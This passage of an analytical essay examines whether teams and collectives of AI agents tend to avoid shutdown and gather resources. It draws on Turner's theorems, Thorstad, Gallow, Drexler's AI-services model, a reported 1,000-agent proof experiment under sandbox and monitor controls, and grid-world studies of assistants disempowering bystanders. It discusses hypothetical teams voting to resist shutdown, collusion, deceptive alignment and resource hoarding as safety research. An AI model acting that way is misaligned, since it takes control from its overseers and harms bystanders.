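Under majority rule, *off* beats both *a* and *b* by two votes to one, so the team shuts down. There are six ways to relabel the options identically on every ballot, including leaving the labels alone. The winner is always the option that takes the place of *off* in the table, which is *off* in two relabellings, *a* in two and *b* in two. So the team keeps running in four of the six, as Pac-Man does.

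The argument works for any neutral voting rule, not only majority rule. A rule is neutral if swapping two options on every ballot also swaps them in the result. Suppose such a rule chooses *off* for some set of ballots. If we swap *off* with *a* on every ballot, the rule chooses *a*, and if we instead swap *off* with *b*, it chooses *b*. Since *a* and *b* both keep the team running, there are two sets of ballots that keep it running for every one that shuts it down, which is all that Turner and Tadepalli's proof needs.

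The count holds even when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose the team prefers off to a, a to b, and b to off, and breaks the tie by picking one of the three at random. It then keeps running with probability 2/3, however we relabel the options. The team therefore tends to stay on even though it has no coherent preference for that or any other option.

Breaking the tie at random matters because a fixed agenda favors whichever option comes up last. That option wins every cycle, as in the database vote.

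### The default decides

Keep the same ballots, but change the rule:

| Rule | Relabellings in which the team keeps running |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 4 of 6 |
| The team stays off unless all three members prefer the same alternative to off | 0 of 6 |
| The team keeps running unless all three members prefer off | 6 of 6 |

The three members don't all agree on any pair of options, so each unanimity rule always yields its default. The members' preferences are the same in every row, so changing the rule alone is enough to take the team from never running to always running.

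If the three members had identical ballots, all three rules would keep the team running in four of the six relabellings. A default therefore matters only when members disagree. Copies of one model tend to rank options alike, so they will often get the same result under any rule. Agents from different developers will fall back on the default more often.

A default of staying off also gets weaker as the number of options grows, because it becomes more likely that everyone prefers some option to off. Suppose that three members rank the options at random and independently of one another. The chance that the team keeps running is then:

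| Rule | 2 ways of running | 9 ways | 99 ways |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off unless all three prefer the same alternative | 21% | 49% | 86% |
| Any neutral rule | 67% | 90% | 99% |
| Running unless all three prefer off to every alternative | 96% | 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

A team that can do only two things is fairly safe if it is off by default, but a very capable team may find something that all its members prefer to staying off. Similarly, members of Wentworth's committees, who have vetoes, find contracts that suit everyone.

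Designers can choose the default. For example, the team's rented machines could switch off every night unless all the agents renew the lease, or run until all the agents cancel it. But the calculation assumes that the rule holds, and a member that can pay for the machines by itself can keep them running without a unanimous vote.

### Which collectives the theorem covers

Before we can apply the count to a collective, three things have to be true of it:

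- **It makes a joint choice.** Some procedure takes the members' inputs and settles on one outcome for all of them.
- **Its members choose from the same options.** The set that requires staying on, or having more resources, also has to be the larger one.
- **Its inputs could as easily have been permuted.** Otherwise, the number of permutations on each side doesn't show which side is more likely.

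A team working on one user's task can meet the first two conditions if it has a way to settle disagreements, such as voting. It only partly meets the third, because the members' preferences come from the task, and a user who wants an online shop was not equally likely to want every other ordering of the outcomes.

The insurer's pipeline makes no joint choice. The insurer can redirect it from car claims to house claims, but no stage's options include keeping the pipeline on or shutting it off. Turner and Tadepalli mention a similar exception. They say that a procedure that is retargetable only over its immediate actions, and not over final outcomes, is less worrying but also less useful.

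A market turns many preferences into one result, so it resembles a voting rule, but not a neutral one. A trade happens only if both sides agree, and otherwise everyone keeps what they have. The market therefore has a default, much like a team that needs unanimity, and the default favors whoever owns the most at the start. Traders also have different budgets, so they choose from different options. Turner's thesis opens with a scenario in which thousands of narrow AI systems compete for people's attention and resources until nobody can uproot them. That could happen, but a theorem about a joint choice gives no reason to expect it.

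Separate copies of a model make no joint choice either, though the theorem may apply to the training process that produced them. If that process is retargetable toward staying on, one training run sets every copy's tendency to stay on. In that case, ten thousand copies are closer to a single draw from the possible preferences than to ten thousand independent draws.

### Does avoiding shutdown lead to catastrophe?

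Thorstad objects that Turner and colleagues prove the wrong claim. The argument for catastrophe needs to show that AI systems will engage in catastrophic goal pursuit. A proof that they tend to avoid shutdown mainly helps to explain why people couldn't stop a system that was already trying to disempower them. Thorstad calls this premise shifting. The formal definition of power doesn't establish catastrophic goal pursuit either, because having POWER just means being well placed to achieve one's goals, which might be benign, such as saving the whales. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that patient optimal agents will gather resources at the expense of others, but they present this as an extrapolation from their results.

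Part of the objection has a good answer, because the proof works for any two sets of outcomes, not only for being off and being on. Let A be what a team can achieve with the machines it has, and B what it can achieve only with more. If B is larger in the right way, the count favors getting more machines. But this shows at most that the team will tend to acquire some resources, not that it will take them from people or keep going until people have none. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that they do not yet formally understand when seeking POWER takes power away from others.

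Thorstad's objection is stronger for groups, because a group can choose something without being able to do it. In Turner and Tadepalli's model, choosing an outcome means bringing it about. But if a team votes two to one to resist a shutdown, the third member may refuse to help or tell the operator. The team still has to carry out its decision, which is harder when members disagree, and that is also when the voting rule matters most.

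### What counts as a separate option

Thorstad's second objection is a thought experiment that replaces the single off state with Dreamland, a huge network of harmless states in which the agent does things like count sheep. The agent can move freely within the network but can never leave it. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do elsewhere, and the theorem then implies that most permutations favor entering Dreamland.

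Thorstad thinks this weakens the argument whether or not agents would enter Dreamland. If they would, we can easily remove the threat by offering them Dreamland. If they wouldn't, because a million ways of counting sheep are all much the same to them, then the number of states doesn't predict their behavior, and it gives us no reason to expect them to avoid shutdown either.

Dreamland is a less convincing fix for a collective whose members choose separately. If each of 100 traders has a 99% chance of entering, the chance that they all enter is only 37%. Any trader who stays outside can carry on and faces less competition for the machines the others no longer use.

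The problem with counting, however, is easier to see in a group, because somebody has to write the ballot. Suppose the three-agent team lists shutdown as three options (off now, off at noon and off at midnight), so that three of the five options now involve shutting down. If we count every relabelling of the five, a neutral rule that picks one winner keeps the team running in 40% of them instead of 67%. But if the members don't care when the shutdown happens, nothing important has changed. Listing b as five slightly different jobs would instead raise the figure.

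The best reply to the Dreamland problem is to permute only what the decision procedure responds to. Turner and Tadepalli do this in part of their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge. They let the reward depend only on how many of each of four kinds of item the player holds, so screens with the same items count as one, and they permute those four values instead of the rewards for every possible screen. If an agent stays in the first room because it values a key more than a sword, swapping the two values sends it out to find the sword. For a team, the equivalent would be to permute the instructions that users actually give, or the goals that training might instill. This answers the problem, but the result then depends on facts about training and use that a theorem can't establish.

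### Could the preferences easily have been different?

Thorstad's third objection also concerns those facts. An agent acts on its actual values, not on permutations of them. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers gives a robber's values, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list greatly increases the number of criminal permutations but doesn't make crime much more likely. Similarly, if people train an AI system reasonably well to accept shutdown, the number of permutations that would resist shutdown is little evidence of how lucky they were.

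Turner and colleagues concede much of this. They note that some permutations may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They claim that without such information we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favor power, and that even someone trying to specify a harmless one may find it hard. That is a reasonable claim about the designer's task, but it is not an estimate of how often designers fail.

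For a group, the answer depends on whether its members go wrong together. Suppose that three agents should all prefer to switch off when a job is done, but that training leaves each with a 10% chance of preferring to stay on. The chance that the team stays on is then:

| Rule | Members go wrong independently | Members always go wrong together |
|---|---|---|
| Off unless all three prefer to stay on | 0.1% | 10% |
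| Majority vote | 2.8% | 10% |
| On unless all three prefer off | 27.1% | 10% |

When members' errors are independent, the theorem's method of permuting every ballot at once is a poor guide, because it would take several separate failures to produce the same result. Thorstad's objection is then stronger for a team that votes by majority or defaults to off than for a single agent. It is weaker for a team that stays on unless everyone objects, since one bad ballot is enough to keep it on. For copies that share a flaw, the objection is about as strong as for a single agent, and adding members gives no protection.

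Groups also change more easily than agents. A user can replace a member, rewrite its instructions or reassign sub-tasks mid-project, and any of these might alter a ballot without new training. In the original team, member 1 only has to rank *a* above *off* to change the outcome from *off* to *a*. A group with a narrow majority for shutting down could easily have decided otherwise, so Thorstad's point is weaker for such a group.

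### Keeping options open

Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues that an agent with random desires will tend to keep its options open, but disputes what this implies. In one example, an agent can take today's prize, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. If there are ten prizes, the first is the agent's favorite only one time in ten, so the agent will usually wait.

However, the option that leads to more choices can be the less safe one. Gallow imagines an agent that can either end the game and certainly survive, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it plays and survives, it faces the same choice again. Other things being equal, an agent with random desires will tend to play, because playing can lead to more choices later. Such an agent also wouldn't necessarily get rid of people. Other agents keep creating new decisions for it to make, so a world without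 humans might offer fewer choices.

This last point is stronger inside a market. Much of what a cargo agent can do depends on what other agents will sell it, and it loses those options if it drives them out of business. The best reply is that it might also gain their ships, which it could then use without their consent. Which effect is larger depends on what the ships can do without their former owners.

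A group can also keep its options open without any member wanting to. If three agents play the prize game together, each with an independent 20% chance of wanting today's prize, the game has a 49% chance of ending today when any one of them can take the prize. The chance falls to 0.8% when all three have to agree. A team that needs unanimity could leave a budget unspent for months because its members can't agree on how to spend it, and an engineer might wrongly conclude that the team was hoarding resources for later.

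Gallow also questions how the theorems describe outcomes. Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, which needn't record how the agent reached them, but real agents may care about that too. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi may not want to interrupt its work to seize more computers, and a team member may want the team to keep running only if the user approves. Turner and Tadepalli's version can handle such preferences because its outcomes can be whole histories. Gallow's prize game also includes the agent's choices in its outcomes, and the preference for waiting remains. But adding such detail can break the symmetry that the count relies on. For example, the outcomes that a team can reach only by ignoring its user may include no copy of "running with approval".

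Gallow told critics of a draft of the paper that the place to object was its probability distribution over desires, and asked which distribution they would use instead. For a collective, that distribution has to cover every member's preferences and how closely those preferences are linked. To predict what the group does, we would also need its decision rule and the result when nobody agrees.

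## The reply that AI services have no goals of their own

The voting calculations assumed that every member of a team ranks the possible outcomes, including those in which the team keeps running. Many AI systems have no such ranking. The model that reads the insurer's forms does nothing to keep itself in use, and the same might be true of a far more capable system.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, turns this observation into a general reply to the power-seeking argument. He describes a future of comprehensive AI services, in which a growing pool of AI services can together do any task people want done, including developing new services. He argues that this pool could do everything the single superintelligent agent of the classic argument could do, without containing or amounting to an agent with a reason to seek power.

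### Limits on each service

Much of this argument rests on limits to each service's task, resources and time. Drexler's favorite example is machine translation. A translator takes in one string of characters and returns another. More knowledge of history, chemistry and human motives would improve its translations, but its task would still be limited to the text it was translating. In a 2018 talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler used this example to show that a system could be superintelligent without being an agent.

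Drexler uses one of Bostrom's theses, orthogonality, to limit the other, instrumental convergence. If any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, then a highly intelligent system can have the goal of translating one sentence. That system gains nothing from stockpiling computers, so intelligence alone does not lead to the aims on Bostrom's list. For a system to pursue those aims, its goal must also concern the future, a condition Drexler finds in Bostrom's discussion.

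Developers also have reasons to limit the resources a service uses, because customers want fast, cheap translations. Drexler compares this with vehicle design, where a race car can't carry a busload of passengers because anything that doesn't add speed gets in the way of it. He likewise expects strong optimization for a limited task to remove abilities and plans that don't serve the task, as long as developers count resource use and side effects against a system.

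Omohundro's argument starts with a system that improves itself. Drexler instead separates the system that does a job from the process that improves it, as makers of self-driving cars do. Each car drives with software that it doesn't change. The manufacturer pools the experience of the whole fleet, trains a new version, tests it and sends it out. A thousand cars gather experience a thousand times as fast as one, so a car that learned only from its own trips could not compete. AI services could take over more of this development work, and AI could then improve faster and faster without any system rewriting itself.

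Drexler's model allows for agents. Drexler counts a self-driving car as one because it plans and acts, and expects people to want many others. But the pool of services supplies these agents as products, each for a particular job, and nobody has to build a general agent first to get general abilities.

Each of these features removes something different from the power-seeking argument:

| Feature | What it removes | What it leaves |
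|---|---|---|
| Tasks end at a set time | The long horizon and the persisting goal | Anything that helps before the deadline |
| Tasks have budgets, and waste counts against the service | Free use of extra resources, and much of the gain from having them | The person who sets the budget |
| Development is a separate process | Omohundro's first step, in which a system improves itself | Rapid improvement of AI as a whole |
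| Agents are optional products | The need for one system that meets all of Carlsmith's conditions | Agents that people build anyway |
| Services have different and sometimes opposed tasks | A single set of preferences for the whole pool | Whatever goals individual members have |

None of these limits removes means-end reasoning. Drexler wants services that plan extremely well, and he relies on the limits to restrict the scope of their plans.

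### Why the pool is not one big agent

People in AI safety have often assumed that a system made of rational agents will behave like a single rational agent. Drexler calls the case for this assumption extraordinarily weak. A well-designed service will satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, but so will a system that acts only once, because it has no second choice that could conflict with the first. We can therefore predict very little about what a system will do from the fact that it satisfies the axioms. There is also no standard way to combine the utilities of several agents into one function for the group.

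Drexler's most basic point is that someone who deals with several AI services can consult one and then ask a competitor to find the first one's mistakes, which nobody can do with a single agent. Treating the services as one agent ignores the disagreement between them, which a client might be paying for.

This reply is convincing within its scope, but it rules out less power-seeking than it seems to. The three-agent team that voted on shutdown had no utility function either, and it still kept running in most relabellings of its ballots. Drexler's pool is protected because its members make no joint choice about whether to continue. If an operator lets them make one, the lack of a common utility function won't be enough to protect against the same result.

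Members might also arrange a joint choice themselves, as Wentworth's committee members did when they signed contracts. Drexler thinks designers can easily prevent this. Agents find it easier to collude when they are few, have similar histories and objectives, meet repeatedly and can see what the others do. Designers can therefore use many different systems, assign some to criticize the rest, wipe the systems' memories between problems, and tell each one only what it needs to know. A single critic that doesn't collude can then expose a deception. These are also sensible ways to get good answers, so Drexler expects designers to adopt them without being forced to.

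### Building a factory with services

To see where a plan would exist in such a system, suppose that a company wants a factory for heat pumps. It has $40 million and 18 months. Drexler lays out a chain of services for engineering design, and an extended version of it could handle the whole project:

| Stage | Plan it holds | What it might ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation service finds out what the owner wants | None | More of the owner's time |
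| Specification service turns the wishes into requirements | None, only a list of requirements | A decision when requirements conflict |
| Design services propose factories, simulate them and score them | Several complete plans that the owner can discard | Computing time to test more designs |
| Critics look for faults in the designs | Ways in which each plan could fail | More data about the site |
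| Owner chooses a design | The plan that the company adopts | A larger loan from the bank |
| Purchasing and scheduling services carry it out | Their own part of the plan | Money, workers and machines |
| Monitoring service compares progress with the plan | A copy to check against | An explanation for delays |

Suppose the purchasing service has $6 million for steel and the price rises by 15%, leaving it $900,000 short. It reports the shortage, and the design services let the owner choose between spending more, building a smaller warehouse, and waiting for the price to fall. A person decides whether more money would help to finish the factory and whether to get it, so the purchasing service never has to find the money itself.

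If the company finds this slow, the owner could appoint a coordinating agent to run the project, approve purchases and move money between budgets. That agent would have an 18-month goal, the ability to plan, and millions of dollars to spend. Even with a deadline and a budget, it would have all four properties that the power-seeking argument requires, because 18 months is long enough for extra resources to help it reach that goal.

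How much the coordinator would gather depends on who pays. Suppose that one crane could finish the lifting in 100 days, that n cranes would take 100/n days, and that each day costs the project $10,000. If each crane costs $100,000, then:

- One crane leads to a total cost of $1.1 million.
- Two lead to $700,000.
- Three lead to about $633,000.
- Four lead to $650,000.

A coordinator that has to pay for the cranes will ask for three. If another department pays, the coordinator has a reason to take as many as it can get, because every extra crane makes its results look better. Drexler's claim that optimization saves resources therefore holds only for resources whose cost is charged to the service.

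### Drexler's later view

Four years after the report, Drexler still thought that its model fitted AI development well, but granted that language models had weakened the argument that a general agent would be harder to build than a set of services. The report had described specialized systems for specialized jobs, and even said that an efficient translation system would never plan a vehicle's path. By then, a single language model could translate, write code and answer medical questions. Drexler also found language models far from reassuring, because a model with no lasting goals of its own can still act as an agent with terrible ones if somebody prompts it to.

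In a more recent essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler accepts that analyses of instrumental convergence are "often correct given their conditions". A system that persistently pursued an unbounded goal would favor survival and resources. But he denies that high capability creates those conditions, arguing that they depend on how people design systems and what tasks they set.

The essay argues partly by contrasting AI development with evolution. Animals that didn't protect themselves left no descendants, so every intelligent creature we know of cares about survival. Developers select AI models for how well they perform tasks, and a model's survival is not part of the training objective. This is a reason not to expect AI to be like an animal, but it doesn't rebut Omohundro's argument, in which a chess robot resists being switched off even though nobody built it to value survival.

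The better part of the case is about how organizations work. In a large project such as a Moon landing, some people propose plans, others choose among them, and teams with fixed budgets carry out the parts while reviewers look for problems. No one person understands or controls everything. Drexler would have AI systems fill these roles, except that people would still choose the plans. A system that has to finish an assignment on time and within budget succeeds by using less. If the project already includes a way to revise its plans, a revision doesn't defeat anyone's goal.

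This shifts the disagreement to training. A deadline in a system's instructions limits the assignment, but not necessarily the system's goals. Training might have given it a broader goal that also leads it to do its assignments well. Drexler's essay lists deceptive alignment among the remaining risks and treats it as an engineering problem. A deceptively aligned system behaves well because doing so serves some other goal. Carlsmith's third premise is that this kind of problem will be hard to solve. The services model reduces the damage when one component goes wrong, but it doesn't show that such failures will be rare.

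### Can services compete with agents?

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who discussed the model with Drexler several times, argues in *Comments on CAIS* that powerful services will be hard to make safe one by one, while weak ones will be hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

One reason is that many tasks don't split neatly. To write about Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep an overall impression of them in mind and revise it along the way, and it isn't clear how separate services for understanding, research and writing could share that impression. Ngo accepts that an advanced system may have parts, but doubts whether people could specify what each part does, since systems that learn their own internal structure often beat ones that people design. If any useful part counts as a service, then so do the lobes of a human brain, and humans can still do harm.

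Drexler replies that a single agent would need all the same abilities, and that combining them in one system hides the complexity without reducing it. This is a good reply to someone who thinks a general agent would be simpler to build from scratch, but a weaker one to Ngo, who claims that training can produce a structure no human designer would have found. Evidence from language models has since supported this claim.

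Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who summarized the report, takes a position in between. Shah expects structured systems of services to come first for any given task, and more integrated systems to replace them as data and computing power grow, but thinks the integrated systems will probably still specialize in limited tasks and so won't search broadly for long-term plans. Shah worries more about systems that keep learning or planning while they work. A model whose weights never change can still carry a plan between sessions if it can write notes to itself.

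Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, argues against relying on AI tools because companies have economic reasons to turn them into agents. A tool that only gives advice has to wait for a person to read it and act, so an agent that can act on its own will often be faster and cheaper. An agent can also choose which experiments to run, which data to collect and how long to think, which makes it better than a tool at the same problems.

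Drexler can accept much of this, since a service may be an agent. Gwern's argument shows that companies will want systems that act with less supervision, but a system can act alone for an hour and then stop. Drexler faces a harder problem if customers will pay more for a whole project than for its parts, because extra resources become more useful to a system as its work lengthens from an hour to a month. *how and why to read drexler on ai*, a guide to Drexler's essays, says that he leaves the question of when people would still want agents underexplored.

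Ngo also asks what would combine the services. An overseer assigning work to other services would need broad knowledge of the world and might have to follow a plan for a very long time. If it had goals of its own, it could use the other services to achieve them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer out of limited services too, which again raises the question of whether such a design could compete. In the factory, the overseer is the coordinating agent, and the owner appointed it because the safer arrangement was too slow.

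### Who stays in charge

Ngo expects the same pressure to reach the top of the company. Once a chief executive can't improve on an AI system's strategic advice, the company has no business reason to keep the executive. The company might then combine its AI services into one system and tell that system to maximize shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

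In the report, however, Drexler gives reasons to think that people will keep the strategic decisions. People will let machines decide when speed matters, as in missile defense or trading over fractions of a second, but strategy usually unfolds slowly enough for a person to consider it. An AI system that could make an excellent decision could also present several excellent options, and a leader in a hurry could choose one quickly. Leaders also tend to like being in charge, and they can approve fast responses in advance, as the United States does with its nuclear strategy.

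This shows that people can keep the final say, but a leader who can't judge the options still depends on whoever wrote them. Drexler proposes training advisers on how well their advice would work if followed, not on whether the client follows it. This training gives an adviser no incentive to manipulate the client. But Drexler admits that competition may favor advisers whose advice is appealing, just as it favors false news stories that attract attention.

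Even if AI services lack ambition and people keep real control of them, those people can use the services to pursue their own ambitions. Drexler expects human organizations that use AI services to keep eagerly pursuing instrumental goals. In the 2018 talk, Drexler worried more about what people would do with AI than about an AI system with its own plans, and said that growth in capabilities that could serve bad actors was "what scares me".

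The heat pump company shows how limited tasks can add up. Suppose the owner wants to dominate the market and asks every three months for a plan to expand the factory by 10%. Each project has a budget, a deadline and the owner's approval, and every service stops when its job is done. After five years, the factory is almost seven times its original size. The owner has the long-term goal and chose expansion as a means to it, so the single-agent argument applies to the owner, and the services are part of the owner's power.

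Owners gaining power through AI services may be better than a takeover by AI, because laws and scruples limit what owners do. But owners have also always needed employees, who sometimes refuse orders. Services that do whatever task they receive would remove that limit. A user can also give an agent the goal of making as much money as possible and let it hire the services it needs. Drexler calls such agents a particularly difficult problem, and the services model makes them easier to build.

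### How companies build agent teams in late 2026

AI companies now run teams large enough to compare with Drexler's model. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which 1,000 agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. All ran an early version of the same model, with one agent as the lead and the other 999 as helpers.

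The team received a list of 60 statements to prove, the last of which was the theorem. It also received the necessary definitions, a one-sentence outline of the proof and 47 smaller results from an earlier proof. The researchers told the lead to divide the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to expect work from the lead, but gave no other guidance on how to organize. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, exchange notes and record finished work. They took 28.7 hours.

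The work on the earlier proof, which Anthropic published in September, was closer to what Drexler described in 2019. Dozens of agents worked for 11 days under a researcher's direction. They used a platform called Prove2Me, which tracked how each statement depended on smaller ones and showed which pieces were ready to work on. Before they moved to that platform, the agents had lost track of the project and stopped working together well. The November team worked without the platform or the researcher's direction. It used a third as many output tokens (the units of text a model writes), and its proof was one-seventh as long.

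This is evidence for Ngo's view that a capable system can organize work at least as well as a structure people build for it. But mathematics is an unusually favorable case, because a computer can check every step of a proof, and nobody can check a factory design that completely before building it.

The limits on the November team came mainly from outside the agents. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access. A classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran, and a separate monitor reviewed the team's actions. The task list was fixed. Some of the team's persistence also came from outside, because the software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time remaining and encouraged it to keep going.

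When the researchers ran 100 agents on one shared machine, more than half of the runs had to stop or restart because memory, disk space or processing power ran out. The researchers, rather than the agents, solved this by giving every agent its own virtual machine. This fits the services model, in which the people running a project notice a shortage and decide what to do about it. But the experiment provides little evidence about whether the agents would have gathered more machines themselves, because the sandboxes gave them almost no way to try.

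Other documents from Anthropic support parts of Drexler's picture. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools that take a clear request and return a clear result, but have more trouble as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Drexler's services are much like those tools. *Building effective human-agent teams* describes a division of labor in which people set the strategy and Anthropic's model, Claude, carries out the work, much as Drexler predicted.

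The least accurate prediction was that different jobs would go to different, narrower systems. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model that has designed three working electronic devices, solved two open problems in black hole physics and helped engineers with large software migrations. Companies can still give such a model a narrow role, but we can no longer infer the model's abilities from its role.

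Two of Drexler's safeguards are weaker when the services are copies of one general model. Drexler wanted different systems to check one another, and warned that similar histories and objectives make collusion easier. A thousand copies of one model that share a task and a database have nearly the same history and objective. Drexler also expected a service to lack abilities its job didn't need, so a translation service couldn't run a company even if asked. A general model has many abilities that any one job doesn't need. If a user gives it internet access, a bank account and an instruction to keep a business growing, the same model that stops after proving one theorem has a long-term goal and the means to pursue it.

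## How separate agents come to compete for resources or gather them together

Suppose many people give agents an instruction like that, each for a different business. Every agent then has a reason to gather money and machines, but one agent's gain can be another's loss, as in the cargo market. A collective's total grows only when its members take something from outsiders or make something new, and it shrinks when they pay outsiders or use things up.

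For example, ten agents might run online shops for ten owners, with $1,000 each. All ten try to increase their balances:

- If five of them each win $200 from one of the other five, the group still has $10,000. If each of the ten also pays a human lawyer $50 along the way, the group has $9,500.
- If each of the ten earns $200 from human customers, the group has $12,000.

The agents could have exactly the same goals in both cases. The difference is whose money they end up with.

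Competition inside a group can make outsiders richer. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026) had two Google Gemini Pro agents bid for shares of a fixed resource. Each agent valued the whole resource at 2, paid whatever it bid, and received a share in proportion to its bid. If both bid 0.5, as selfish players eventually would, each gets half the resource and a profit of 0.50. If both bid 0.1, each still gets half, but the profit is 0.90. Together, the agents therefore lose 0.80 to whoever runs the market when they make the higher bids. When the researchers pointed out in the prompt that everyone would gain from lower bids, the agents gradually lowered theirs.

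Counting how often agents seek power is therefore a poor way to tell whether their group is gaining power. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, counts an act as power-seeking if it aims mainly at control, influence or a surplus beyond what the agent needs to survive in the short term. Examples include seizing factories and attacking others while already secure. If the victims belong to the same community, many such acts could occur while the community's total power stayed level or fell.

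Transfers between members still matter, because they change what each member can do. Li and Dennis warn in *The Benefits of Power Regularization in Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2024) that training a team only to do its task well can concentrate power in one agent, whose failure or hostility would ruin the results for everyone. They measure one agent's power over another by how much it could lower the other's reward by acting against it for a single step. If one of the ten shop agents ended up with all $10,000, the total would be the same, but that agent could afford things that none of the ten could before.

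### Adding up power

Power is harder to add up than money, because what an agent can achieve depends on what the others are doing. Turner's POWER measure was for a single agent in a fixed environment. Jacob Stavrianos, in a project that Turner mentored, extended it to games with several players:

POWER(i, σ) = E[max over a of f(i, a, σ)]

- σ lists the strategy that each player is following.
- f(i, a, σ) is the reward that player i can expect from action a if all the others keep to their strategies.
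- The maximum picks out player i's best action.
- E is the average over the goals that player i might have.

Stavrianos then looked at constant-sum games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same number. In such a game, the players' POWERs add up to at least that number, and to exactly that number only in a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

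For example, suppose a grain agent and a coal agent are competing for a $100 contract. Each sends a ship north or south. The grain agent wins if both ships go the same way, and otherwise the coal agent wins. If both always send their ships north, the grain agent has a POWER of $100, because it is already winning. The coal agent also has a POWER of $100, because it could win by going south. The total is $200, although there is only one $100 prize. If both agents choose by tossing a coin, neither can do better than an average of $50, and the total falls to $100.

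The general proof works the same way. A player's best available action gives it at least as high a payoff as its current strategy, and the payoffs from all the players' current strategies add up to the fixed sum. The best payoffs therefore add up to at least that sum, and any excess comes from mistakes that some player could exploit. Stavrianos suggests that as agents get smarter and make fewer mistakes, power becomes scarcer and one agent's gain increasingly comes at another's expense.

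This sum doesn't measure the group's power. If the grain and coal agents joined forces, they would get $100 between them whatever they did, so the $200 sum when they play badly doesn't mean that they could achieve more together. The theorem also assumes complete conflict, so it can't show that agents with unrelated goals will come into conflict. Turner has since added a warning to the post that treating a reward function as an agent's goal is a misconception, because rewards shape a system during training and need not become its goal.

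### Unrelated goals in a grid world

Harris and Suo (2022), in *Instrumental convergence*, and two companion posts, tested what happens when goals are unrelated. Their experiments had two agents on a small grid: H, which stood for a human, and A, which stood for a powerful AI that learns much faster. They proceeded in steps:

1. They gave H many different random reward functions and found its best policy for each one, with A moving at random.
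2. They froze H's policies, so that H could no longer adapt.
3. They gave A its own random reward functions and found its best policy against each frozen version of H.
4. They calculated both agents' POWER for every pair of positions, averaged over all these goals.

On a three-by-three grid, two agents have 81 possible pairs of positions. When the agents always had identical rewards, their POWERs were identical too. H even had slightly more POWER with A in the center and itself in a corner (0.921) than with the positions reversed (0.914), because A could use the better position on behalf of both.

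When the agents' rewards were independent of each other, the correlation between their POWERs was about −0.5. Positions that were good for one agent tended to be bad for the other. H, for example, did best when it was in the center and A was stuck in a corner. Harris and Suo then mixed independent rewards with identical ones, and the rewards had to be identical about 20% of the time before the correlation rose to zero.

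A larger maze with 31 cells gave more varied results. In one version, the agents could not occupy the same cell. This rule reduced the conflict between agents that cared mostly about the near future, because both had fewer options when they stood next to each other and so did better apart. It made the conflict worse when the agents planned further ahead. A then had the most POWER when it could trap H in a dead-end corridor. The value of this trap appeared quite suddenly as Harris and Suo increased the agents' planning horizon.

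They called their results "direct experimental evidence for the instrumental convergence thesis", but also said their conclusions rested on anecdotal examples, not a systematic investigation. *Rational Superautotrophic Diplomacy (SupraAD)* (2025) objects that experiments like this one may create the conditions for competition in which one side must lose.

This objection has some merit. The agents in the 3-by-3 grid got in each other's way, even though they could pass through each other, because each agent's reward depended on where both were. Whenever A moved, the rewards in all the cells around H changed. If H's reward had depended only on its own position, A's moves would not have affected it. The experiment shows that unrelated goals can lead to conflict when each agent's goal depends on things the other can change. Agents that share a computer or a shipping route are often in this situation,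 but two agents working on separate machines may not be.

The set-up is also a poor model of a collective of equals, because A learns how to deal with H but not vice versa. In Thorstad's terms, the results are evidence for goal realization more than for goal pursuit.

### Helping one person at another's expense

Later work has moved from random goals to assistants with a particular job. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, put three agents on a 5-by-5 grid: a user, a bystander, and an assistant trained only to help the user. They measured how much the bystander's actions affected where things would stand three steps later, and compared this with an assistant that acted at random. They tried two ways of helping. One assistant maximized the user's control over the future, and the other inferred the user's goal and worked toward it. The table shows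 how often the bystander lost control, out of 100 layouts for each kind of assistant:

| What the assistant can do | Maximizes user's control | Infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from anywhere | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

Nobody told the assistants to harm the bystander. In some layouts, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left it there because letting the bystander out would not help the user. The 96% figure came from assistants that kept freezing the bystander when it came near the user. Yang and colleagues suggest that these assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise. The other kind of assistant had planned for a bystander that moved at random, so it had less reason to stop the bystander from moving.

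More capable assistants were not always worse for bystanders, and their objective mattered a great deal. When Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to increase the control of both the user and the bystander, it left the bystander with more control in 52% of the 106 layouts where the original assistant had taken some away. In the rest it made no significant difference, and the user earned less reward. Their example is a scheduling assistant that keeps reserving scarce meeting rooms for a manager. If every employee had such an assistant, each employee would be a bystander to all the others, and the assistants could keep competing for the rooms without increasing the number available.

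In *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, Adam Oberman (2026) rejects POWER, partly because the results depend on which goals the researcher averages over. Oberman instead measures a person's power by what they can still guarantee for themselves, whatever the AI does. By this measure, the grain and coal agents each have $50 however badly the other plays, because either can toss a coin, so their total power no longer rises when agents make mistakes.

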